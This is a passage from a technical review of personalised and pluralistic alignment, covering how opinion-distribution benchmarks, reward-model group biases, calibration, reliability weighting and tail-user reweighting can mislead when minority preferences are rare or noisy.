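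For one annotator, accuracy on harmlessness rose from 12% to 53%. This is probably because annotators chose "neutral" for 44% of harmlessness pairs, while the unpersonalised judges chose it for only 1% to 2%. A few examples could show the model that someone often chose "neutral". Among the ten people who did both tasks, those who chose it often in one tended to do so in the other (correlation 0.73). PersonaJudge may therefore have learned how willing people were to pick either answer, which is useful for predicting their labels but of little use for working out which answers they would want to read.

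## What do benchmarks of opinion distributions show, and what can they hide?

A developer can check whether a language model gives each answer about as often as people do, rather than whether it predicts one person's judgement. If 70% of a country supports a policy, about 70% of the model's answers should support it. Researchers call this distributional alignment. They usually measure it with opinion polls, which record minority views as well as the most common one. But a model can score well without ever giving the minority's answer, and even a perfect score doesn't show that it serves any particular person well.

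### Two distance measures

Total variation adds up the differences between the two sets of shares and halves the result:

TV(P,Q) = ½ Σ |P(a) − Q(a)|

Here P(a) is the share of people who choose answer a, and Q(a) is the model's share. The distance is 0 when the shares are identical and 1 when people and the model have no answers in common.

Suppose 90% of a population answers yes and 10% answers no, while a model always answers yes. The total variation distance between the two distributions is ½(0.1 + 0.1), or 0.1. If the score is one minus this distance, the model gets 0.9, even though it never gives the minority's answer. A model that answers yes 80% of the time also gets 0.9, but it over-represents the minority. A model that always gives the majority's answer loses an amount equal to the minority's share of the population, so the penalty for leaving out a view is smallest when the view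 is rarest.

In their survey *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) make the same point with three answers. If people split 70/20/10 and a model splits 70/30/0, the distance is again only 0.1. They recommend checking separately whether the model still gives the less common answers. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, another common measure, does detect this failure, because it becomes infinite when a model gives zero probability to an answer that some people choose.

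Total variation also ignores the order of the answers. Suppose everyone answers "a great deal" on a four-point scale that ends in "not at all". A model that always answers "a fair amount" is nearly right, but its total variation is 1, the same as for a model that always answers "not at all". Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, therefore used the Wasserstein distance, which is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other. Work means the amount of probability moved times the number of steps it moves:

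W(P,Q) = Σ |F_P(k) − F_Q(k)|

F_P(k) is the share of people at or below point k on the scale, and F_Q(k) is the same share for the model. With N answer options, the distance W is at most N − 1, so the score for one question is 1 − W/(N − 1). The "fair amount" model now scores 0.67 and the "not at all" model scores 0.

The Wasserstein distance can penalize a model even less for leaving out a minority's answer. If 90% of people answer "a great deal" and 10% answer "a fair amount", a model that always gives the majority's answer scores 0.97. If the 10% answer "not at all" instead, the model scores 0.9.

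### From opinion polls to benchmarks

Santurkar and colleagues built OpinionQA from 1,498 multiple-choice questions in 15 Pew Research Center polls of Americans. They calculated how the whole sample and each of 60 demographic groups had answered. They showed each question to nine language models and recorded the probability each model gave each option, leaving out refusals.

On most topics, the models matched the American public about as well as Democrats and Republicans match each other on climate change. Training on human feedback made the match worse and moved models towards the views of liberal, educated and wealthy people. In answers from one such model, text-davinci-003, Joe Biden's approval rating was above 99%. All nine models represented people over 65, widowed people and Mormons poorly. Asking a model to answer as a member of a group helped only a little.

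These models are long out of date, but their scores show how the measure behaves. Ada, a small model with no feedback training, scored 0.81 for very conservative people and 0.79 for very liberal people. The much more capable text-davinci-003 scored 0.66 and 0.71. A model can score well by spreading its probability over the options, whether or not it has learned anything about the group. Santurkar and colleagues called OpinionQA a probe and warned developers against optimising for it indiscriminately, partly because matching some groups' views, such as racist ones, may be undesirable.

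GlobalOpinionQA, also from 2023, extended the method to countries. Wu and Bodhwani list it as a source of national answer frequencies. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026) cites it as evidence that language models match Western values more closely than non-Western ones.

### Which groups do reward models match worst?

Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, applied the method to seven open reward models, using 493 OpinionQA questions. Elle paired each question with each possible answer, recorded the rewards and converted them into shares:

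share of answer c = exp(r_c) / Σ exp(r)

With two answers, this is the Bradley–Terry rule.

The reward models best matched the opinions of people from the American South and people with less formal education, and did relatively well for people with incomes below $30,000. This partly reverses the pattern in the older language models, which leaned towards educated and wealthy people after feedback training. The reward models did worst for some religious groups and for people at the political extremes.

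Elle calculated rank correlations between the reward models to see whether they ranked the groups in the same order. The correlations averaged 0.67 over all groups, where 1 means identical orders and 0 means no relationship. Agreement was high for income groups (0.91), political parties (0.83) and age groups (0.80), but lower for education (0.42) and ethnicity (0.30).

For US citizenship the correlation was only 0.05, but this category has just two groups, so any two models either agree or disagree completely. With seven models, the average is 0.05 when five favour one group and two favour the other. On PRISM, correlations ranged from 0.08 to 0.66 across traits. The order of groups is therefore fairly stable for some traits in American polls, but it would be risky to assume that a new reward model will fail the same groups. Elle collected most of the data in 2024, and newer reward models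 may differ.

The low scores for people at the political extremes may come more from how their answers are distributed than from bias against their views. A group with strong opinions gives many answers at one end of a scale, so a model with spread-out answers will match that group badly, whichever end it is. Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision*, found a similar pattern across five language models, with average scores out of 100 of 84 for moderates, 81 for very liberal people and 77 for very conservative people.

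Elle also tried three ways of telling the reward models which group to represent. Most of them matched the groups better without these instructions.

### Correcting the shares

Kambhatla and colleagues tried correcting a language model's answers after the fact, a method they call supervised calibration. They trained a regression on pairs of percentages, such as the 60% a model gives an option and the 25% of people who choose it. The regression converts the model's percentages into estimates of the human ones, which the researchers rescale to add up to 100%. They tested 15 models on 92 questions from three surveys, which covered American opinion, attitudes to science and health around the world, and values.

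Calibration improved the match in 94.8% of settings, by an average of 16.3 points out of 100. A group's answers to between one and ten survey questions were usually enough training data. But the gains went mostly to groups that the models had matched badly, and the match got worse for some well-matched groups. The table shows averages over five models for questions about science and health.

| Region | Before calibration | After calibration |
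|---|---|---|
| Central Africa | 69.7 | 81.1 |
| South America | 73.3 | 83.9 |
| Western Africa | 80.6 | 89.4 |
| Northern Europe | 86.2 | 84.1 |
| Australia and New Zealand | 85.6 | 82.6 |

Each group had only four to six test examples, so few of the changes for individual groups were statistically significant.

Calibration can raise a model's score without making its answers better informed. On the values survey, when the prompts mentioned no demographic group, nine of the 15 calibrated results for the five main models were exactly 80.3. These came from four models with original scores between 46.5 and 75.3. Three of the models also had identical calibrated scores for each income group. The regression probably discarded the models' answers and gave every option an equal share. If so, an equal split would score 80.3 on those questions without a language model.

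Scores also depend on whether researchers ask a model to state percentages or sample its individual answers. In Kambhatla and colleagues' tests without demographic prompts, the five main models averaged 80 with stated percentages and 64 with sampled answers. A model may correctly state that 10% of people hold a view and still never express that view when someone asks it a question. Stated percentages therefore test whether a model can describe a population's opinions, and the answers its users read may not reflect that description.

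### Training on whole distributions

Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, changed the model itself. Jo trained a small language model, with 1 billion parameters, to reproduce the full spread of answers to OpinionQA questions. The training loss for each question was

−Σ P(a) log Q(a)

This loss is lowest when the model's shares equal the human ones, and it grows without limit as the model's share for an answer that a minority actually gives approaches zero. Training on it should therefore preserve minority answers better than training on the most common answer alone.

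Training reduced the average Wasserstein distance from 0.22 to 0.13 on questions the model had not trained on. More than half of this gain could have come from making the model less certain. When Jo adjusted only the original model's temperature, a single setting that flattens or sharpens all its probabilities, the distance fell to 0.17. Training reduced the distance further because it can also change which answers the model ranks first.

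Jo then trained separate models on eight topics and tested each one on the other topics. Nearly every combination improved the match. Training on questions about politics or COVID-19 helped most with questions about trust in institutions, and training on technology companies and AI helped with questions about online life. But the model trained on the mixed OpinionQA questions got worse at a test of general knowledge.

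Jo ran a second experiment with open-ended questions from the game show *Family Feud*, in which 100 people give short answers. Before training, none of the model's answers matched a human answer on about 30% of the questions. Training reduced this to 20% on new questions. It also improved the model's general knowledge but made its creative writing worse. The trained model cut off about one story in three and often told jokes without the punchline.

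Jo measured the match with whole samples of respondents, so the results do not show whether small groups benefited.

### Helping one group at another's expense

Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, looked for such differences between groups in September 2026. They used the World Values Survey question "How important is God in your life?", which people answer on a scale from 1 to 10. People's average answers were 2.8 in China, 6.4 in Slovakia and 6.7 in the United States. The researchers defined 63 groups by country, sex, age and education, and asked each of three models to answer 100 times as a member of each group.

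The table shows the average Wasserstein distance on a scale from 0 to 1, where lower is better. Each model's country of origin is in brackets. Slovakia stands in for Poland, which the survey did not cover.

| Groups from | Bielik-11B (Poland) | Gemma3-12B (United States) | Qwen3-4B (China) |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 0.173 | 0.199 | 0.436 |
| Slovakia | 0.249 | 0.306 | 0.286 |
| United States | 0.288 | 0.293 | 0.348 |

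No model did best on its home country or the stand-in for it, and Qwen did worst on China. Bielik and Gemma had low distances on China, but this doesn't prove that their answers were based on information about Chinese opinion. About half of the Chinese respondents answered 1, so a program that always answered 1 would have a distance of about 0.20, almost the same as Gemma's. No single answer could do as well for Americans, because their answers are more spread out.

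Czolgowski and Iyasele then took the five groups that Bielik matched worst, all of them American, and fine-tuned the model on their most common answers to 236 questions unrelated to religion. The distance on the question about God fell for all five groups, by an average of 16.8%. For the other 58 groups, the average distance rose by 0.019, which was not statistically significant.

That small average hid large changes in opposite directions. The match improved for 20 of the 23 Slovak groups and worsened for 20 of the 23 Chinese groups, whose distances rose by 50% on average. For Chinese men over 65 with little education, the distance more than tripled. Bielik's five worst-matched groups were all American before fine-tuning and all Chinese after it, and four of those Chinese groups were over 65. Fine-tuning had pushed the model's answers upwards for every group, which improved the match for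 the more religious countries.

The same method backfired on Qwen, where fine-tuning on the five worst-matched groups, all Chinese, increased the distance for four of them. Czolgowski and Iyasele suggest that Qwen's smaller size and earlier feedback training may explain this, but they tested neither explanation. The study covers only one question and three countries, so it can't show how common such trade-offs are, but it does show why a developer needs to check each group after trying to help one of them.

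A perfect overall score can hide large errors about each group. Wu and Bodhwani imagine two equal groups, one of which answers yes 80% of the time and the other 20%. A model that swaps the two rates still matches the overall 50/50 split, but its total variation distance from each group's answers is 0.6.

### How opinions go together

A model can match every group's distribution of answers on every question and still miss which opinions occur together in the same person. Suppose 100 people answer ten yes-or-no questions, and each question splits them 90/10. The same ten people might be in the minority every time, which would make their views consistently unusual. But the splits would be the same if each person were in the minority on exactly one question, and then nobody would have consistently unusual views.

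A model that answers every question 90/10 gets a perfect score for both populations, but the two would need different compressed models. If a table records each minority answer as 1 and every other answer as 0, describing the first population exactly takes one axis and describing the second takes ten.

Statisticians call the split on each question a marginal distribution, and the pattern of answers across questions the joint distribution. In January 2026, Williams and colleagues tested whether a better match on the first brings a better match on the second. They took 193 questions from the World Values Survey and ten overlapping groups, such as women, Germans and conservatives. They compared two ways of making a small language model, Phi-3 Mini, represent each group:

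- In persona prompting, they told the model which group to represent.
- With OpinionGPT, they used versions of the model that other researchers had fine-tuned on Reddit posts from each group.

For each question and group, they sampled 500 answers.

OpinionGPT came closer to the human marginal distributions for eight of the ten groups. Persona prompting often produced one stereotypical answer, which reduced the variety within a group, while OpinionGPT often exaggerated that variety.

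To compare how opinions go together, Williams and colleagues calculated each group's average answer to the 175 questions with ordered answers. For every pair of questions, they measured whether groups with a high average on one tended to have a high average on the other. This gave them about 15,000 correlations for the human data and the same number for each method. They then calculated how closely each method's correlations followed the human ones, first for single questions and then for 12 broad topics. A score of 1 would be a perfect match.

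| Source of answers | Match for questions | Match for topics |
|---|---|---|
| Human averages, shuffled between groups | −0.004 | 0.001 |
| OpinionGPT | 0.090 | −0.018 |
| Persona prompting | 0.158 | 0.240 |
| One half of the human sample against the other | 0.999 | 0.997 |

Both methods did badly, and the one with the better marginal distributions did worse. On topics, OpinionGPT did no better than shuffled data. On single questions, the size of its correlations was closer to that of the human ones, but the error was still large.

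This is good evidence that matching the answers to each question separately does not guarantee matching the relationships between questions, although it comes from only one small model. The evidence does not show whether a model can reproduce the combinations of views that individual people hold. Williams and colleagues compared the averages of ten groups, and those averages could stay the same whether or not the same people were in the minority on each question. They also sampled every answer separately, so no simulated person answered the whole survey. They suggest letting each answer depend on the previous ones, which would produce complete sets of answers to compare with those of real respondents.

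### Why small groups need large samples

When developers divide a population into ever smaller groups to find people with unusual views, the number of groups grows quickly and some can have very few respondents. Czolgowski and Iyasele started with 72 combinations of country, sex, age and education, and nine of them had fewer than ten respondents. They left out social class because adding its five categories would have produced 360 combinations, many with fewer than five respondents.

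With so few people, the survey is an unreliable measure of the group's opinions. Suppose 10% of a group holds a view and a survey reaches ten members of the group. There is a 35% chance that none of the ten holds the view, and a model that never expresses it would then get a perfect score. On average, a model with exactly the right 90/10 split would have a total variation distance of 0.07 from the sample, while a model that always gives the majority's answer would have a distance of 0.10. With 300 respondents, the average distances would be about 0.01 and 0.10, making the two models easy to tell apart.

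Czolgowski and Iyasele saw the same effect. The 95% confidence interval for a group's distance was less than 0.05 wide with more than 300 respondents but about 0.30 wide with around ten, which is wider than the whole range of country averages in their study.

Wu and Bodhwani advise researchers to report how many people are in each group and to check whether finer divisions reveal differences larger than the uncertainty. They also suggest partial pooling, which reduces noise in a small group's estimate by using data from other groups. However, pooling can also pull a group with truly unusual views towards the typical answer. Of the 18 entries for distributional alignment in their survey, ten compare models with countries or regions and only five with smaller groups.

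### Why a group score cannot measure service to one person

Larger samples would improve the estimates for groups, but demographics predict individual judgements only weakly, and people within a group disagree. Suppose 90% of a group prefers one kind of answer and 10% prefers another, and a system knows nothing else about the group's members. It could serve them in three ways.

| How the system chooses an answer | Benchmark score | Majority members who get the answer they prefer | Minority members who get the answer they prefer |
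|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives the majority's answer | 0.9 | 100% | 0% |
| Picks at random, 90/10 | 1.0 | 90% | 10% |
| Learns each person's preference and follows it | 1.0 | 100% | 100% |

The second and third systems both get a perfect score, although the second gives nine in ten minority members the wrong answer. The second system also satisfies fewer people overall than the first, 82% compared with 90%, despite scoring higher.

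## How can a rare preference be told from noise?

To find the people a model serves badly, a developer has to measure its accuracy for each person, usually on a handful of comparisons. With so few, much of the ranking of users is due to chance. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 65% for every user. If the developer tests it on ten comparisons per person, its measured accuracy will still average about 39% for the tenth of users with the lowest scores.

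The number of correct predictions for one user follows the binomial distribution:

P(k correct) = C(n,k) × 0.65^k × 0.35^(n−k)

With n test comparisons, the share of correct predictions has a standard deviation of √(0.65 × 0.35 / n), which is 15.1 percentage points when n is 10. The lowest tenth of a bell curve averages 1.755 standard deviations below the mean, which here is 65 − 1.755 × 15.1 = 38.5%. Adding up the binomial probabilities directly gives 37.4%.

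With 15 comparisons per user, the standard deviation falls to 12.3 points. The worst tenth of users then averages 43.4% by the bell-curve approximation and 42.8% by exact calculation. Even with 100 comparisons per user, it averages only about 57%.

A worst-decile accuracy means little without this baseline. Meta Reward Modeling, a method that gives tail users more weight, has a reported worst-decile accuracy of 37.9%. If average accuracy is 65%, chance alone could produce a figure that low with ten comparisons per user, but not with 100.

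The baseline can be even lower because test comparisons are often not independent. One choice among four answers can produce three pairs, and a model that scores the chosen answer too low is likely to get all three wrong. If 15 pairs were five such sets, each entirely right or entirely wrong, the worst tenth would average 28%.

A developer can estimate how much of the spread in users' scores is real by subtracting the variance due to chance. Suppose scores on 15 independent comparisons have a standard deviation of 15 points. Chance alone would produce a standard deviation of 12.3 points, which leaves √(15² − 12.3²), or about 9 points, of true variation. The worst-scoring tenth of users would average about 39% on this test but about 56% on a second one of the same length, because bad luck partly explains many of their low first scores. If luck were the only cause, they would average 65% on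 the second test.

Measures of inequality have the same weakness. In *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic*, Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues (2026) studied a system that uses a user's history to help sort news articles into categories. For each of 323 users, they compared the system's accuracy when it was given that user's own history with its accuracy when it was given a random other user's. In the larger of two models, the top tenth of users accounted for 51% of the total effect, which seems to show that a small minority gets most of the benefit.

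But each user had only about five test articles. When Romanova and colleagues redrew every user's results from the common pool, so that nobody truly benefited more than anyone else, the Gini coefficient fell only from 0.761 to 0.758. The standard deviation of the benefit across users was 0.323, above the 0.294 expected by chance. This is weak evidence that users differ, and it does not show which of them benefit.

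### Does a personal part improve prediction?

Reward Basis Decomposition (RBD), which Eldagla and colleagues introduced in November 2026, is the LoRe variant with signed weights described earlier. It tests directly whether preference data contain individual tastes that a low-rank model can use. It splits each user's weights in two:

r_u(x,y) = e(x,y)ᵀ V (w̄ + δ_u)

The weights w̄ are the same for everyone, and δ_u is user u's departure from them. Training penalises large departures. Setting every δ_u to zero leaves one reward function for the whole population, so the difference in accuracy with and without the δ_u terms measures what they add.

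Eldagla and colleagues found no detectable benefit from the personal part of the model on the Community Alignment dataset. They used 200 annotators who worked in English, with a median of 225 preference pairs each. The full model correctly predicted about 67% of held-out choices, three points more than the pretrained reward model it started from. Removing the personal part changed accuracy by 0.07 points, with a standard deviation of 0.19.

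The penalty on departures might have suppressed real differences, so Eldagla and colleagues varied its strength and then removed it, but the personal part still did not help. It also did not help the 141 people with at least 200 pairs or the 37 with at least 250, so a shortage of data is not an obvious explanation.

Another test was to predict each person's choices with a reward fitted to a randomly chosen other user. On Community Alignment and PRISM, that reward did about as well as the person's own. On the synthetic population with planted tastes, the person's own reward did 40 points better.

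On that population, signed weights let RBD do with one axis what LoRe needed two to do. But when Eldagla and colleagues fitted one axis to the 200 real annotators in five separate runs, the weights reversed the population's reward in only 13 of 1,000 cases, and accuracy did not improve.

A method that finds no preference may be unable to detect one. To check this, Eldagla and colleagues planted preferences in PRISM's response embeddings. They chose a direction, removed any existing preference along it, and gave two groups of users opposite preferences. With 15 pairs per user and a signal half the size of a typical difference between two responses, test accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. A personal reward predicted 88% of choices, compared with 57% for a single shared reward.

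The planted preferences were strong, and many users shared them. Eldagla and colleagues acknowledge that their controls do not rule out weaker individual preferences, or ones the embedding encodes differently. Even in the synthetic population, RBD matched only about half the users to their own planted direction. All the tests used one pretrained reward model and two real datasets.

The null result is also an average. If 1% of users gained ten points from personal weights, the average would rise by 0.1 points, well within the noise. In a sample of 200, that 1% would be two people. So the result counts against the idea that most annotators have strong individual tastes that this kind of model can learn, but it provides little evidence about a few people with rare tastes.

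An earlier study with real users found something similar for a different method. For *PRISM-X* (2026), Kirk, Liu and colleagues brought back 530 PRISM participants after two years to chat with four models without knowing which was which. One, the individually tuned model, used P-RLHF to learn a vector for each participant from their PRISM ratings. Another, the pooled model, learned from everyone's ratings together. Participants preferred the individually tuned model's first response in 31.8% of trials and the pooled model's in 28.5%. After longer conversations, they rated the individually tuned model 1.5 points higher on a 100-point scale. These results suggest a small average benefit, but they do not show whether people with unusual tastes gained more than others.

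### A formatting fault that looked like success

High accuracy, like low accuracy, may not reflect people's preferences. Eldagla and colleagues had to correct LoRe's released code before they could compare LoRe with RBD. The code stored each chosen response as plain text but each rejected response as a list, so the rejected text reached the model inside brackets and quotation marks. A reward function could pick out the chosen response because it had no brackets.

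Held-out accuracy was about 98% with this fault and about 59% without it, the same as for the pretrained reward model. Testing on held-out data didn't reveal the fault, because those pairs had the brackets too.

The 98% comes from running the released code. The original paper, by Bose and colleagues, reported 71.0% for LoRe on PRISM, against 62.5% for a single shared reward. Correspondence between the two teams indicated that the fault also affected these published figures, so the gap between them is no longer good evidence for personal weights.

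Testing each user's weights on other users' choices would probably have exposed the problem. The brackets mark the rejected response for everyone, so one person's weights would have predicted another's choices almost perfectly.

### How consistently do people choose?

Even a perfect model cannot predict choices that people make at random. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared pairs of answers to their own past questions. One answer in each pair used remembered facts about the participant. Ten people repeated 75 of these comparisons three days later, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68.0% of the time. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called an answer "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better".

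These rates set a rough limit on a model's accuracy. If someone picks a given answer with probability p each time, two choices agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Agreement of 68% corresponds to p = 0.8, so the best possible model would be right 80% of the time. If some choices are firm and the rest are coin tosses, the limit could be as low as 68%. The sample is small, with a margin of error of at least 11 points, and the calculation ignores people who changed their answer to a tie. Still, 65% accuracy on real comparisons may be closer to the limit than it looks.

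People are not fully consistent within one session either. Kirk and colleagues asked participants to rank and rate four models, and the top-ranked model also had the highest rating 69% of the time. Yet 92% of participants agreed that the description of their ideal AI they had written two years earlier still reflected their preferences. That figure probably overstates stability, because it is easy to agree with one's own words. People may also have stable general preferences but apply them inconsistently to particular answers.

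Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that some ratings recorded as preferences don't reflect any preference. They compared 683 pairs of ratings in PRISM, each given by one person to nearly identical exchanges, and found that 20% of the pairs differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One participant rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100.

They then examined 44 inconsistent ratings of identical exchanges. In their judgement, 57% reflected no real opinion, and 32% reflected opinions formed on the spot, such as whether a neutral answer about a celebrity was balanced or evasive. These percentages cover only ratings that were already inconsistent, and sorting those ratings requires guessing at people's reasons.

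Removing inconsistent people to reduce noise can also remove a point of view. In PluriHarms, where 100 people rated how harmful prompts were, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the more consistent half gave ratings 13 points higher on average. Part of this difference may come from the scale itself, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Whatever the cause, the less consistent half was more permissive on average, and leaving out highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

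### Reliability weighting and its blind spot

A developer who collects several judgements of each pair can estimate reliability without repeating any questions. In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026), Huang, Zong and colleagues assume that each pair has a hidden "true" label: A is better, B is better, or they tie. Their method alternates between two steps:

1. It infers the true label of each pair, giving more influence to annotators whose labels have been informative.
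2. It re-estimates how often each annotator gives each label when the true label is A, B or a tie.

An annotator's reliability score is the average of three rates: how often the annotator is right when A is better, when B is better and when the two tie. The method then gives a pair more weight in training if reliable annotators agree about it.

Under this scheme, a consistent dissenter can look worse than someone who guesses. Noor, the annotator who minds condescension but not swearing, disagreed with four unanimous colleagues on 40 of 100 comments. If the colleagues' view counts as the truth, Noor was right about none of the 20 rude comments and 60 of the 80 acceptable ones. With two possible labels, that gives a reliability of (0 + 0.75)/2, or 0.375, while random labels would score about 0.5. Noor's share of the vote would fall from 20% to 9%. In the first step, Noor's "rude" would count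 as evidence that a comment was acceptable, because Noor had said it only about comments that the others accepted.

The scores can also be low because an annotator has labelled very few pairs. Among the 227 annotators of MultiPref, one of the two datasets that Huang and colleagues used, the average reliability was 0.65, but a few people scored below 0.4, which Huang and colleagues attributed mainly to how few pairs they had labelled. Someone whose long-run rate of agreement with the consensus is 65% has about a one in eight chance of agreeing on no more than one pair out of four. The chance of agreeing on no more than 10 pairs out of 40 is negligible.

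Reliability weighting improved the language models that Huang and colleagues trained. With DPO on MultiPref, for example, one model's length-corrected win rate against a reference model rose from 35.6% to 38.3%. But an automatic judge picked the winners without considering any particular user's preferences, so the test could not detect whether the models got worse for people with unusual tastes. The method also classed 29% of pairs as ties, up from 12%, and dropped them from training. Some of those pairs were probably too close to call, but others may have revealed a minority's taste.

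Unlike reliability weighting, training that focuses on tail users gives extra weight to people whose choices the model predicts badly. Noor would get more weight, but so would Bea, who tapped at random on a train. Both methods rely on the mismatch between a person's labels and the model's predictions, which doesn't show whether the cause is a rare preference or noise. Reliability weighting therefore rightly discounts Bea's labels but wrongly discounts Noor's too. Tail-focused training avoids that mistake, but it gives Bea's random taps more influence over the shared axes without making them any easier to predict.

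A gentler option is to treat a person with few labels as probably average instead of unreliable. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, does this for the way people use PRISM's rating scale. The method estimates a slope and an offset for each person, which convert rewards into that person's scores, and pulls both towards the population average. The weight on the person's own estimate is

ω = τ² / (τ² + V)

Here τ² is the true variance between people and V is the error variance of this person's estimate. If τ² is 1 and V is 4/n for someone with n labels, the weight is 0.5 with four labels and 0.9 with 36. Someone truly three units from the average would get an estimate of about 1.5 units with four labels and 2.7 with 36.

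The adjustment helps most people but hurts real outliers with little data. In Raj's tests, it helped 72% of raters and hurt 28%. Raj advises developers to check its effect on minority raters separately, because the people with the fewest labels may come disproportionately from underrepresented groups.

Raj's results also show that PRISM contains real individual differences, but mainly in how people use the scale. The typical error in predicting a person's scores fell from 25.5 to 23.3 points, and most of the gain came from the offsets, which shift all of a person's scores by the same amount. The share of pairs in the right order stayed at 68.3%, because this shift does not change which answer the person prefers.

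### Tests that separate the two

The best test is to ask people again about the choices where they disagreed with the majority. A person with a rare taste will mostly disagree again. Someone who picks at random will disagree about half the time, and someone with a common taste who made a mistake will usually switch to the majority's answer. The developer should wait a few days before asking again and swap the positions of the two answers, because a person who always clicks on the left would otherwise look consistent.

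Repeating a comparison can show that an annotator's choice is consistent, but not what the annotator meant by it. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive. Both could choose consistently while judging different qualities, so a developer would have to ask them what they meant.

A real taste should also carry over to new questions. A developer can fit a person's preferences on half of their comparisons and check whether the fit predicts the other half better than the population's preferences do. This takes more data than most people supply. A developer needs roughly 25 independent comparisons to tell a user with a true accuracy of 40% from one with 65%, if the user was chosen in advance. Searching 1,000 users takes more than 60 comparisons per user, because the usual 5% threshold would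 flag about 50 ordinary users by chance. No one in the PRISM split that Eldagla and colleagues used had more than 32 held-out pairs.

Comparing a person's own model with another user's model shows whether the fit is personal, but the result depends on which other user is chosen. In the news task, a person's own history scored 10.1 points higher than a random user's. Romanova and colleagues found that the article categories alone, without any text, reproduced 86% of that gap, so most of it came from differences in subject. Against the history of a similar user, the advantage was 3.6 points. For people on whom the system had not trained, this advantage was 0.65 points, with a margin of error that included zero.

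*UXBench Pro* (2026) applies the same control to user profiles. An automatic evaluator preferred the response written without a profile in 62.5% of comparisons, but in only 54.8% when given the user's true profile. Substituting a scrambled profile removed 57% of that shift, so some of the change came from having any profile at all. The share of the shift due to a true match was 66% for users who express themselves freely and 34% for quiet ones. For someone with a suspected rare taste, a fair control would be a person who asks about the same subjects and has supplied as much data but does not share the taste.

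A negative result from any of these tests is informative only if the test could have detected a rare taste. A developer could check this by planting a realistically rare preference in the data. For example, they could give 20 of PRISM's users the same artificial preference, make those users as inconsistent as real people are, and leave everyone else's choices unchanged. Repeating this with weaker preferences and fewer users would show how weak or rare a preference can be before the method misses it. The two-group experiment on PRISM shows that RBD can recover a strong, widely shared preference from 15 pairs per user, but no one has yet reported how RBD performs when only 2% of users hold the preference.

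## Does giving tail users more weight help?

Ordinary training usually counts every user's errors equally. A developer who worries about tail users can count theirs more heavily by minimising a weighted loss:

L = Σ ω_u L_u

Here L_u is user u's average loss per comparison, and ω_u is the weight the developer gives it. Setting every ω_u to 1 gives ordinary training. Whether giving tail users larger weights helps depends on why the model fits them badly and whether the developer has identified them correctly.

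### What weights do in the 200-user example

In the 200-user example, 190 people care only about brevity, ten care only about humour, and the model has one shared axis. Suppose the developer gives each of the ten a weight of ω and everyone else a weight of 1. If the axis points at an angle θ away from brevity and towards humour, the weighted squared error is

190 sin²θ + 10ω cos²θ

When ω is below 19, this total is lowest at θ = 0, so the axis stays on brevity and the ten gain nothing, even if each counts 18 times as much as another user. Above 19, the total is lowest at 90 degrees, and the axis flips to humour. The model then fits the ten perfectly but predicts 50% for every comparison the other 190 make, and the unweighted average error rises from 0.05 to 0.95. At exactly 19, every direction gives the same total, so no weight makes a compromise better than both extremes.

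The flip is so sudden because the two tastes have nothing in common. If the ten also liked brevity, with vectors of (0.6,0.8), a larger weight would turn the axis gradually. With a weight of 10, the axis would capture 62% of their preferences, up from 38%, and 93% of the majority's, down from almost 100%.

A model with a single reward function for everyone also changes gradually as the weight increases, because its best reward function is the weighted average of all users' preferences. Giving the ten tail users a weight of 5 reduces the squared error for each of them from 1.8 to 1.25 and raises it for everyone else from 0.005 to 0.09. At a weight of 19, the model rewards brevity and humour equally, and every user has a squared error of 0.5.

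With two axes, the ideal model fits all 200 people exactly, so any positive weights give the same answer. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) credits the general result to Hidetoshi Shimodaira, who showed in 2000 that weights can have no effect when a model can describe the data correctly. The 2021 paper adds that unweighted fitting is then the best choice, given enough data.

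Weights still matter when data is limited. With a weight of 5, any improvement for the ten tail users changes the average loss about four times as much as it does with equal weights, so a developer who watches that average is less likely to stop training too early for them. But the extra weight also adds noise to estimates of whatever the two groups have in common, such as a liking for accurate answers. By a standard formula, (Σω)²/Σω², a weight of 5 makes estimates about as noisy as if they came from 131 equally weighted people instead of 200. A weight of 19 reduces that number to 38.

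User weights can affect only the shared part of a low-rank model, its axes. Once the axes are fixed, the best numbers for each user minimise that user's own loss, and multiplying a loss by 5 doesn't move its lowest point. A user who has supplied too few comparisons therefore gains nothing directly from a larger weight.

Giving tail users more weight can help when tastes overlap enough for a compromise, or when the model has an axis that training has left unused. If the model has too few axes and the tastes have nothing in common, reweighting only changes which users the model serves poorly.

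### Why the effect can fade during training

Weights lose much of their influence when a neural network can fit every example it trains on, as large networks often can. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that weights changed what deep networks learned early in training, but that the effect shrank with each further pass through the data if the network could separate its training examples. Penalizing large parameters restored some of the effect. Byrd and Lipton considered this remedy awkward because developers have no obvious way to work out which penalty corresponds to which weight. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) cites other work in which weights affected larger models less than smaller ones.

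This could matter for reward models such as LoRe, which reproduced nearly all its training choices on Community Alignment. Another option is to discard some of the majority's data. *How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?* (2022) shows in theory that this can help minorities in very large models. But in the 200-user example, making the groups equal would mean discarding the data of 180 people.

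### Meta Reward Modeling

The most direct test on real preference data comes from *One Adapts to Any*, which introduced Meta Reward Modeling (MRM) in January 2026. Each user's reward is a weighted sum of two shared reward functions, much as in LoRe. MRM differs in how it finds a user's weights. It learns a starting point from which a few examples should be enough to reach them:

1. Split each user's training comparisons into a small part (10%) and a large part (90%).
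2. Begin with the same starting weights for everyone, and adjust them with one training step on the user's small part.
3. Measure the loss of the adjusted weights on the large part.
4. Change the starting weights and the two shared functions so that this loss would have been lower.

For a new user, the developer takes the learned starting weights and adjusts them in the same way.

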